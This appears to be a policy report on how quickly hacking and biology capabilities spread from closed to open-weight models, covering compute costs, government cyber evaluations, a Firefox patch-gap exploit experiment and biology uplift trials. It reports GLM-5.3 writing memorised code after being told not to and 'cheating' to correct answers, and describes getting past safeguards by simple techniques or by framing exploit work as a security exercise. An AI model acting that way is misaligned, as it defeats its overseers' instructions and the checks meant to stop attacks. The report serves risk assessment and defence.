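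| Model | Parameters | Memory for the weights | 32 GB cards needed to hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | 160 GB | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 377 GB | 12 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 44 |

All three models use only some of their parameters for each token (104 billion for Kimi K3, according to Moonshot AI), which makes them faster than their size suggests. It doesn't much reduce the memory they need, because different tokens use different parameters and the full set has to be available.

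Rounding the weights this far seems to have little effect on performance. camel-ai's *GLM-5.3-W4A8* is a compressed version of GLM-5.3 that anyone can download. It takes up about 400 GB, slightly more than the rule predicts, partly because some layers stay at one byte per parameter. On GPQA Diamond, the set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 90.3% over four attempts at each question, against 89.7% for Z.ai's official version, a difference easily explained by chance. It also predicted unfamiliar text almost equally well. camel-ai did not compare the two on long agent tasks, where small errors have more time to accumulate.

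A model also needs memory for a cache of intermediate results, which it stores for every token so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. The cache grows with the length of the text, so an agent that reads a large program and keeps a record of hundreds of steps needs a large one. On a server with eight data-centre cards and about 1,128 GB of memory in total, camel-ai found room for a cache of 608,000 tokens alongside the official version of GLM-5.3 and 1.26 million alongside the compressed version.

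### Models that fit on one gaming card

In August 2025 Epoch AI measured how far the best models that fit on a single gaming graphics card trailed the frontier. It first worked out how large such a model could be. On the RTX 5090, a cache for about 8,000 tokens and the supporting software take up roughly 9 GB. The remaining 23 GB hold about 40 billion parameters at 0.54 bytes each, which is typical for this degree of compression. The limit for the older RTX 4090, which has 24 GB, was about 27 billion parameters.

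The researchers then collected scores for small open-weight models and for the best models of any kind. They fitted a straight line to each group's top scores over time and averaged the distance between the lines.

| Measure | Average lag of models for one gaming card |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge and reasoning) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
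| LM Arena (people vote between two models' answers) | 12.4 months |

The three shorter lags are not independent, because the Intelligence Index includes the other two tests. Epoch AI also warned that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. In Epoch's data, Microsoft's Phi 4, released in December 2024 with about 15 billion parameters, scored 57.5% on GPQA Diamond, a level that OpenAI's o1-mini had passed three months earlier. But on LM Arena, Phi 4 ranked below the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which had scored only 31% on the same science questions. Tuning may not fully explain the difference, since voters also reward style, but anyone who looked only at the science score would have badly underestimated the lag.

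Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concluded that any frontier capability would probably be "widely available and unrestricted in less than a year". That is too strong a conclusion for agents, because none of the four measures tests whether a model can work through a long task, and the calculation of model size allows only a short cache. Epoch AI noted that reasoning models' answers could average 20,000 tokens, which would raise the cache to about 16 GB and, by the same arithmetic, leave room on the card for only about 25 billion parameters.

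Some people run larger models at home by keeping part of the weights in the computer's ordinary memory or by compressing them further. Epoch AI expected these methods to shorten the lag only modestly and to reduce speed or quality.

If models that run on a gaming card still lag the best closed model by 6 to 12 months, METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months implies that the closed model can handle tasks 3 to 10 times as long. The best open-weight model of any size was only 93 days behind on 3 December, by Raschka's count. A group with a few thousand dollars therefore has good reason to use a model too large to run on its own computer.

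### Renting a server

Four data-centre cards with 141 GB of memory each are enough to run the compressed GLM-5.3. The H200, a card of this size, cost a median of $4.47 an hour to rent across 69 providers in August 2026, according to Akash Network, which runs a marketplace for computing. Four would cost about $18 an hour, or $430 a day.

Kimi K3 needs a bigger machine, and Vast.ai, another rental marketplace, recommends a server with eight Nvidia B300 cards. The B300 cost $7.98 an hour in the August figures, and EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put it at $10.85 on 28 November. Eight would cost between about $1,500 and $2,100 a day at those prices. The two prices come from different indices, so they don't show exactly how much rents rose, but the H200 may well have cost more in November than in August.

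With $10,000, a group could run Kimi K3 for about five days at the November price, or GLM-5.3 for about three weeks at the August price. With $1 million, it could run Kimi K3 for more than a year.

A group with enough money to rent a server may still be unable to find one. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported earlier in 2026 that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. Such a shortage hurts a company that needs thousands of GPUs more than a group that needs eight for a week, though it raises the price for both.

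### Buying access from a host

Independent hosts run open-weight models on their own servers and charge by the token. One host, Featherless, charges $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.3. Moonshot's own service charges $2 for input and $10 for output for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Willison notes that this is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 and the same price as GPT-6.1 Sol. The strongest open-weight models are therefore not always cheaper than closed ones. In September, Mozilla put the best of them at 60% of the leading closed model's price.

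For a group running a single agent, using a host is much cheaper than renting a server. With eight cards, camel-ai got 149 tokens a second from the official GLM-5.3 when the model handled one request at a time. If eight H200s ran at that speed, a million tokens of output would cost about $67 at the August rent, 15 times what Featherless charges. Handling many requests together lowers the cost per token. With 256 short requests at once and two copies of the compressed model, the same cards produced 3,249 tokens a second, which would reduce the cost to about $3 per million. Hosts have enough customers to keep their servers this busy, but a small group would have to run a large number of agents at once.

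A host may also limit what the model can do. Featherless allows GLM-5.3 only 32,000 tokens of text at a time, so an agent on a long task would have to keep summarising or discarding its earlier work. Kimi K3 can take in about a million tokens if the machine has enough memory.

The cheapest route, having a host run the model, also exposes the group most. A host sees every prompt and answer and can ban users, as the developer of a closed model can. A company that rents out a server knows who paid and can see how much data the machine sends and to which addresses, but it would have to inspect the machine to read the prompts. If a group runs the model on its own card, nobody else sees the prompts, although the victim of a hacking attempt may still notice the attack. A group that wants both a strong model and privacy therefore has to rent a server or spend far more to buy one.

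### What a long run costs

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of open and closed models and compared their running costs. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the cost of a 100-million-token agent run on a simulated company network. The last column shows how many such runs $1,000 would buy.

| Model | Cost of a 100-million-token run | Complete runs for $1,000 |
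|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 (closed) | about $85 | 11 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | $46 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight) | $1.19 | 840 |

These costs use the developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open-weight models elsewhere, so its own bill may have been different.

GLM-5.2's run cost only 46 cents per million tokens on average, probably because an agent resends much of the same text to the model at every step, and hosts charge less for text they have already processed. For GLM-5.3, Featherless charges 26 cents per million tokens for this repeated text instead of $1.40. Multiplying a long run's tokens by the ordinary price can therefore greatly overstate its cost.

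A cheap run is useful only if the model can do the job. GLM-5.2 got about as far into the network as Opus 4.5, but DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI also compared costs on shorter tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. This comparison is fairer, but it excludes tasks that the cheaper model failed at least once.

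Low prices let a group make many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

$1,000 buys 21 runs of GLM-5.2, which would give a 66% chance of at least one success if each run had an independent 5% chance. Even hundreds of runs would all fail if the model could never complete a necessary step. Real attempts are also not independent, because a defender who notices an early failure may block later ones. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders.

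### Better software and the skill to use it

Better scaffolds written after a model's release also work with weights that people have already downloaded. A scaffold might save the agent's findings in a file so that it doesn't lose them, make the agent test each result before moving on, or split a job among several agents.

Small improvements matter most in long tasks because one mistake can spoil all the later work. AISI's main simulated network requires 32 steps. A hypothetical agent that got each step right 95% of the time and could not recover from an error would finish 19% of its runs. A scaffold that caught half of the errors would raise the success rate per step to 97.5% and the share of completed runs to 44%.

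A scaffold cannot supply every missing ability. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to the 11th step and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had failed to keep a long plan going. A better scaffold might well fix a planning problem but would help much less with missing skill. AISI did not tune its set-up for the open-weight models, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

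Software can also make the same model run faster. camel-ai tested a technique in which a small extra part of GLM-5.3 predicts the next token and the full model checks the prediction. With no further training, this raised the official version's speed on a single request by 73%, from 86 to 149 tokens a second. An agent with a deadline can use the extra speed to take more steps or try again.

Running a model on a rented server takes an experienced engineer, but not someone who could train a model. camel-ai publishes the few lines of commands needed to start its compressed GLM-5.3. The model then accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's service, so much existing agent software can use it with little change. Setup is still difficult because this version works only on one generation of Nvidia's data-centre cards, needs recent test versions of the supporting software, and on the wrong card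 can fail with an error that does not mention the card. A host handles all this, so its customers need only enough programming skill to set up an agent.

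## How fast hacking capability spread in 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Only selected cybersecurity defenders could use it, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic considers it the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (programs that turn software flaws into working attacks) from start to finish on its own. In late August, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which on some tests builds exploits about as well as Mythos Preview does.

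### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Another closed model came close to Mythos Preview within weeks. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated company network, which it did in three of ten runs. At the end of April, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed it in two of ten, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). With so few runs, this difference is weak evidence that Mythos Preview was more capable. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview, while GPT-5.5 was generally available with safeguards.

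Open-weight models took longer. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3 by 27 July. GLM-5.3's weights came out about 20 weeks after the announcement of Mythos Preview. Those 20 weeks are the replication lag only if GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview, and test results conflict on whether it does.

### The UK test of July 2026

In July, before GLM-5.3 was released publicly, AISI published its first comparison of how well open and closed models hack. It used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding flaws, attacking websites, breaking weak encryption or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen tasks suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 suit an apprentice with one to three years' experience, 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years, and eight suit an expert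 with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each.

GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. It did so at all four difficulty levels, although the eight expert tasks are too few to say much about that level. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI also ran its full set of 96 tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens per task, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed ones.

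The simulated network, which AISI calls "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines in four sections. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete all 32 steps. Each model had ten runs. On this network, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and was not among the best closed models at hacking. AISI found similar results on its other simulated networks.

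AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The earlier figure comes from internal tests that AISI has not published in detail, so outsiders can't check how comparable the two are. AISI also warned that the new figure does not predict how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen.

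### Why the lag was longer on the network

A model that fails one narrow task can still succeed at the next, but the steps on the network form a chain, so a model that cannot get past step 12 never attempts step 20. Small differences in reliability also compound over 32 steps, so two models that score almost equally on separate tasks can complete the network at very different rates.

GLM-5.2 reached the seventh step with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, but it stalled at the 11th and fell short of Opus 4.6, released in February. AISI therefore matched it with Opus 4.5, released in November. The gap between those two releases accounts for the whole difference between a lag of four months and one of seven. If Anthropic had released an intermediate model in January, the measured lag on the network might have been five months.

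AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than narrow tasks. The lack of tuning for open-weight models probably also matters more in a run of 100 million tokens than in a short one. The longer lag on the network is still plausible, since attacking a network takes more than solving separate tasks, but its exact length is uncertain.

### Other tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

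The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, found in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6. This again gives a lag of four months. The model's general ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so on CAISI's tests hacking ability had spread about two months faster than general ability.

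A study that measured hacking tasks by how long they would take a person found a somewhat longer lag for GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model. Ten security professionals helped the researchers estimate times for 291 tasks. The best models succeeded half the time on tasks that would take a person about 3.2 hours, and GLM-5 trailed the best closed models by 5.7 months, according to 4o4-ai, a website that summarised the newsletter Import AI's account of the study.

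The software around a model can matter as much as a few months of progress in the model itself. The security firm Semgrep tested how well models could find a common flaw in web programs that lets a user open other people's records by changing an identifier. The score combined the share of flaws a model found with the share of its reports that were correct. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* reports that GLM-5.2 scored 39%, ahead of two set-ups of Anthropic's Claude Code at 37% and 28%. Semgrep's own system, which guides models through a procedure built for this task, scored between 53% and 61%.

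In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of AISI's network on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole network in one of ten runs. The lag between the first closed model that could complete the network at all and the first open-weight one was only 111 days, counting from the announcement of Mythos Preview to the planned release of K3's weights. But by then the most reliable closed models were completing the network in six or seven runs out of ten.

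Although K3 could occasionally break through a weakly defended network with planted flaws, the same assessment found it much weaker at building exploits. The assessment tested this with ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the fix, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The most serious exploits allow "arbitrary code execution", which means the attacker can make the program run any instructions. The best closed models achieved this on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and K3 on none.

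### GLM-5.3

The table compares GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score with those of other models. ExploitBench counts 16 possible steps towards a full exploit, and each score is the share of these steps that the model completed across all 41 flaws. The figures for GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5 come from Z.ai, as Baptista and Chen reported in a news story on the announcement. Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations, is a version of Claude Fable 5 without its hacking safeguards.

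| Model | Who can use it | ExploitBench score | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Anyone, from June | 21.4% | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Anyone, from July | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic's customers | 38.1% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI's customers | 40.7% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Anyone, from August | 54.4% | Z.ai |
| Mythos Preview | Vetted organisations | 57.2% | CAISI |
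| Mythos 5 | Vetted organisations | 78.0% | Z.ai |

GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview scored less than three points apart, which is too small a gap to interpret when different organisations ran the tests. GLM-5.2, for example, scored 21.4% in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint one. The rise from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 is far too large for differences in testing to explain, and a second government body, Japan's AI Safety Institute, found something similar. It reported on 30 October that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

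GLM-5.3 is better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws in code and confirm that they are real, Z.ai reported scores of 84.5% for GLM-5.3 and 83.8% for Mythos 5. In a timed test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours, 58% as many as Mythos 5. After six hours it had completed 130, or 53% as many. Mythos 5, the closed model, gained more from the extra time, as the results on AISI's network would suggest.

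In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's assessment published on 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete exploits without human help. They also cited a 17 September CAISI assessment that found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking. *GLM-5.3*, a post on the Spanish-language blog of the company Donweb, gives the counts behind the comparison with Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56. If both models had the same number of attempts, chance could easily explain the difference. On that assumption, both failed more than four-fifths of the time, so an attacker using either would need to try repeatedly.

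In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increased the hacking ability available to criminals, but acknowledged that the model could also help defenders.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these conclusions. It sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and the danger of an unrestricted model helps justify its decision to restrict its own. Its finding that GLM-5.3 is good at hacking is still credible because CAISI, the Japanese institute and Z.ai all reported strong hacking skills. The comparison of safeguards deserves more caution because Anthropic chose the attacks and designed one of the sets of safeguards being compared. The comparison also hardly matters to people who run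 the downloaded weights themselves.

Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. Each required the model to plan a route, carry out several dependent stages and recover when something failed. GLM-5.3 refused none of the attacks and completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) also reports that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

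Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that Irregular first saw closed models begin to make this kind of progress with GPT-5.2, which came out more than eight months before GLM-5.3's weights. The true lag is probably shorter, because Irregular found only that the progression started with GPT-5.2, not that GPT-5.2 did as well as GLM-5.3.

In a separate test, Irregular inserted flaws into open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model had memorized in training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that has memorized the original program can spot what was changed, which is much easier than finding a flaw in the original. Scores on such tests therefore overstate how well a model would find unknown flaws. Irregular had seen closed models use memorized code too, so comparisons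 between models may be less distorted than the scores themselves. When Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to write out memorized code, the model repeatedly did so anyway.

### Close on exploits, months behind on an index

On 16 October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed models in hacking, based on an index that combines several tests. Counting back from the release of its weights, GLM-5.3 would match closed models from about February, two months before Mythos Preview. Yet GLM-5.3 built exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. These findings can both be right, because the index also counts skills in which GLM-5.3 improved less.

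CAISI's index gives an idea of the arithmetic. It estimates an ability a for each model and a difficulty d for each task, on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten:

odds of success = 10^((a − d)/400)

On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 was roughly 275 points behind Mythos Preview on this scale, and GLM-5.3 was about 20 points behind. CAISI also tests models on "capture the flag" challenges, which are security puzzles that require finding a hidden piece of text. GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of these and Mythos Preview solved 65.6%, a difference of nearly 190 points. If GLM-5.3 had improved on exploits but not on these puzzles, an equal average of the two tests would still place it about 105 points behind Mythos Preview. The real index uses more tests and a more careful method, and GLM-5.3 surely improved at other things too, but a model trained hard on one skill will usually score lower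 on a broad index than on a test of that skill.

Mythos Preview's large jump in capability also lengthens the measured lag. Ho found in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* that the model was a large step forward in exploit building, which older tests had hidden because models already solved nearly all their tasks. Anthropic had the same difficulty when it released the model, because no public exploit test was hard enough. ExploitBench came out shortly afterwards. An open-weight model that scores just below Mythos Preview on an index is matched only with earlier closed models, so one more point could shorten its measured lag by about two months.

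This may also explain why CAISI found in June that hacking ability was spreading faster than general ability, while Epoch AI later found it spreading more slowly. In May, Epoch AI had estimated the general lag at four months. In June, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from February. If the best open-weight model in late August was still only slightly better than those February models, its lag would have grown from four months to more than six, even though open developers had made progress.

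The table brings the measured lags together. "Not stated" means that the published figure names no single closed model as the match.

| Source and test | Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests of 2025 | Several, January to September 2025 | Not stated | 6 to 10 months |
| Study reported by 4o4-ai, length of tasks | GLM-5 | Not stated | 5.7 months |
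| AISI, 70 narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, 70 narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, 32-step network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, hacking index | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI and CAISI, first completion of the network | Kimi K3 | Mythos Preview | Under 4 months |
| Exploit building, several sources | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview, approximately | Under 5 months |
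| Epoch AI, hacking index | Best available in October | Not stated | 6 to 7 months |

For someone who needs only one skill, the row for that skill is the relevant one. A defender worried about criminals building exploits from published fixes had less than five months to prepare after Mythos Preview was announced. An organisation worried about reliable attacks on whole networks had longer, because Kimi K3 got only about halfway through AISI's networks on average.

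### The Firefox experiment

Epoch AI also tested GLM-5.3 on a real program, the Firefox browser. Programmers who fix a flaw in an open-source browser usually publish the corrected code before the update reaches users. During this interval, called the patch gap, an attacker can study the correction, work out the flaw and attack people who still have the old version. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to build an attack using only the information that was public when each version of Firefox came out.

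GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions of the browser released between 17 September and 26 October. In each case, opening a malicious page in a test copy of the browser would have been enough to let the attacker read files on the computer, including saved passwords. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. No company hosting the model, including Z.ai, blocked the work. The researchers described the work to the model as a security exercise, but say they otherwise behaved like real attackers.

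Their total spending on Firefox exceeded $100,000. That included building a realistic offline test environment and many preliminary experiments. If preparation costs $100,000 and each attack a further $1,000, the average cost of attacking n releases is

$100,000/n + $1,000,

which is $101,000 for one release, about $17,700 for six and about $2,900 for a year of weekly releases. This assumes that the same preparation keeps working, which is doubtful when Mozilla, Firefox's developer, changes the browser every week.

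A small group could afford this, and its members would not need to know how to build a browser exploit, because the model built it. Ament and colleagues point out that exploiting the patch gap used to require much time and expertise, or special access to a frontier model.

The experiment does not show that unskilled people could have done the whole job. Ament and colleagues designed their set-up to imitate an unsophisticated hacker, but they are professional AI researchers, and they spent most of the money finding a set-up that worked. A group without that experience might spend the same amount and fail. But only one team has to find a working set-up. If that team sold or published it, others would pay something closer to $1,000.

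The six successes in six attempts were not independent, which makes them weaker evidence of reliability. The attacks on the most recent versions all combined a flaw revealed by a published fix with a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported the second flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, and they expect later attacks to be harder. That single repair may have stopped several of the six attacks from working, but GLM-5.3 or a stronger model might still find another such flaw.

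Similar attacks on Google Chrome failed, although the researchers also spent around $100,000 on them. ExploitBench tests attacks on V8, which is only one part of Chrome. GLM-5.3 scored almost as well as Mythos Preview on that test but could not compromise the full browser. Ament and colleagues do not consider the failure strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. They expected Kimi K3.1 Pro to be better than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work, and Moonshot published that model's weights a few days later.

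Both browsers now release updates weekly. An attacker who starts on release day and takes two days to build an attack could use it for about five days before the next update, and for longer against anyone who delays updating. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep security fixes private until they can send them to users. That would help less as models get better at reading programs without their source code, which Anthropic has shown Mythos can do with Windows.

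### What the tests leave out

Breaking into a real organisation is harder than completing AISI's simulated network. Nobody monitors that network for intruders, it has no defensive software, and setting off an alert carries no penalty. Its designers also built in a complete attack route and gave each model initial access. UK AISI and CAISI therefore concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once someone had given it initial access.

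The tests of exploit building also omit much of an attack. ExploitBench gives the model a known flaw and its fix. The Firefox experiment had no real victims, so the researchers did not have to lure anyone to a malicious page, avoid detection or make money from stolen passwords. By 6 October, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, according to Nathan Lambert of Interconnects, whom *GLM-5.3* cites. But attacks can take months to come to light.

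Other features of the tests make open-weight models look less useful to an attacker than they are. CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, which ordinary customers cannot do. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-building tasks, which did not state a harmful purpose. A small group would gain more from a slightly weaker model that does the work than from a closed model that blocks its requests. The tests also use a model alone, whereas an experienced hacker could help it past a step where it gets stuck.

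Tests without active defenders exaggerate what both open and closed models can do. On a well-guarded network, defenders would probably hinder open models more, because an intruder there has to stay unnoticed for hours or days and change plans when a defender reacts, and open-weight models have trailed furthest on long tasks. The lag for attacks on such networks is therefore probably longer than the four months measured on narrow tasks, but nobody has published a test that measures it.

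## Biological and chemical capability

In biology and chemistry, a model mostly supplies knowledge, such as explanations, plans and advice when an experiment fails. Someone still has to obtain materials and equipment and do the work by hand, whereas an agent that breaks into a company's network carries out the attack itself. Much of the manual work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people usually pick up through experience. The replication lag therefore measures only how soon the model's knowledge becomes available, and anyone who wants to cause harm with it may need far longer. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) describes the gap between AI's abilities on a computer and physical work in a laboratory as a significant constraint.

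### Open-weight models on biology tests

Open-weight models were already close to closed ones on biology in 2025. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b that August, OpenAI tested it on questions about tacit knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model o3. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, and the best models of either kind came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. A good score on such a test means that a model can describe what an experienced researcher would do, but not that a beginner could follow the description.

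The lag in 2026 seems similar. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, by SecureBio, which develops biosecurity tests for AI, put closed models around four months ahead of open ones. The Next Web reported that SaferAI found GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 solved 74.5% of olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology, while three leading closed models solved between 79% and 83%. Each score has a margin of error of about three points, so the gap is modest.

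The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American company Reflection AI, compares 13 open-weight models, including Beam itself, on four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. In three of the tests, a model had to pick every correct statement from a list and no incorrect ones, while in the fourth, a set of advanced research problems, it wrote its own answers.

| Test | Expert reference score | Kimi K3 | Best open-weight model |
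|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 33% | 59.3% | Kimi K3, 59.3% |
| Advanced research problems | 14% | 47.9% | Kimi K3, 47.9% |
| Virology | 21.1% | 50.5% | GLM-5.2, 56.4% |
| Human pathogens | 31% | 60% | Beam, 61% |

All 13 open models beat the expert score on human pathogens, and the top five were within one point of each other. The comparison did not include closed models, so it cannot show how far open models lag behind them, but it shows that expert-level scores are no longer limited to closed models.

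Closed models still have stronger safeguards than open-weight models. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Reflection AI found that Beam refused 65% of the requests in SecureBio's set of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 each refused at most 36%. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models, though it did not check whether the answers were accurate. If open-weight models are four months behind closed ones, a closed model's safeguards keep its biological knowledge from the public for only about four months.

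There is much less evidence on chemical weapons than on biological ones. Reflection AI judged that Beam added no material chemical risk beyond comparable open-weight models, but that does not show how far those models trail closed ones. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists human trials from 2023 to 2026, most of which cover only biology. As with biological weapons, a person with a good plan still has to obtain the ingredients and make the substance safely.

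### Trials of written and computer work

Researchers use the word "uplift" for how much better people do with AI than without it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists two early trials from 2024, one with 15 small teams and one with 30 experts. Neither found a significant benefit. A later trial found that people scored 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.70 times as high with Claude Sonnet 4.

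*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial with 57 biology novices and eight sets of questions and computer tasks. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with AI and working with only the internet. The other 47, who could program, each worked under only one of these conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%.

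The trial's headline figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds, not of accuracy. A success rate of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives a success rate of about 18%, or 3.6 times the original. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, corresponds to success rates of about 12% to 27%.

Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use AI or ask colleagues, so the comparison favours the novices somewhat. On one long virology task, AI made no clear difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because everyone had received the key scientific paper, which left less for a model to add. If so, AI helps most when people still have to find and combine the information they need.

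Open-weight models have since passed the models used in this trial, at least on test scores. The trial's models, working alone, scored 49% on the molecular biology test, ten points below Kimi K3's later result. The two results may not come from identical questions, but a group can probably now download a model that would help with written tasks at least as much as the leading models of mid-2025 did.

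A smaller trial suggests that a capable model is not enough for most beginners. Reflection AI gave 20 people with no science or engineering education five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Nine of the ten who used Beam and eight of the ten who used Kimi K3 scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, which was about 85% of that group's combined score.

The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot establish Reflection AI's conclusion that neither model materially helps novices. The one high score also deserves more attention than the median, because a rare success could matter if enough people tried.

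### Trials in a real laboratory

Laboratory trials are slower and more expensive, and most have been tiny. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists two from 2025. One, with eight people, found no evidence of uplift. The other, with ten people, slightly favoured the AI group but was too small to be conclusive.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest such trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked on separate tasks that together modelled the production of a virus, using one that does not cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the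 usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

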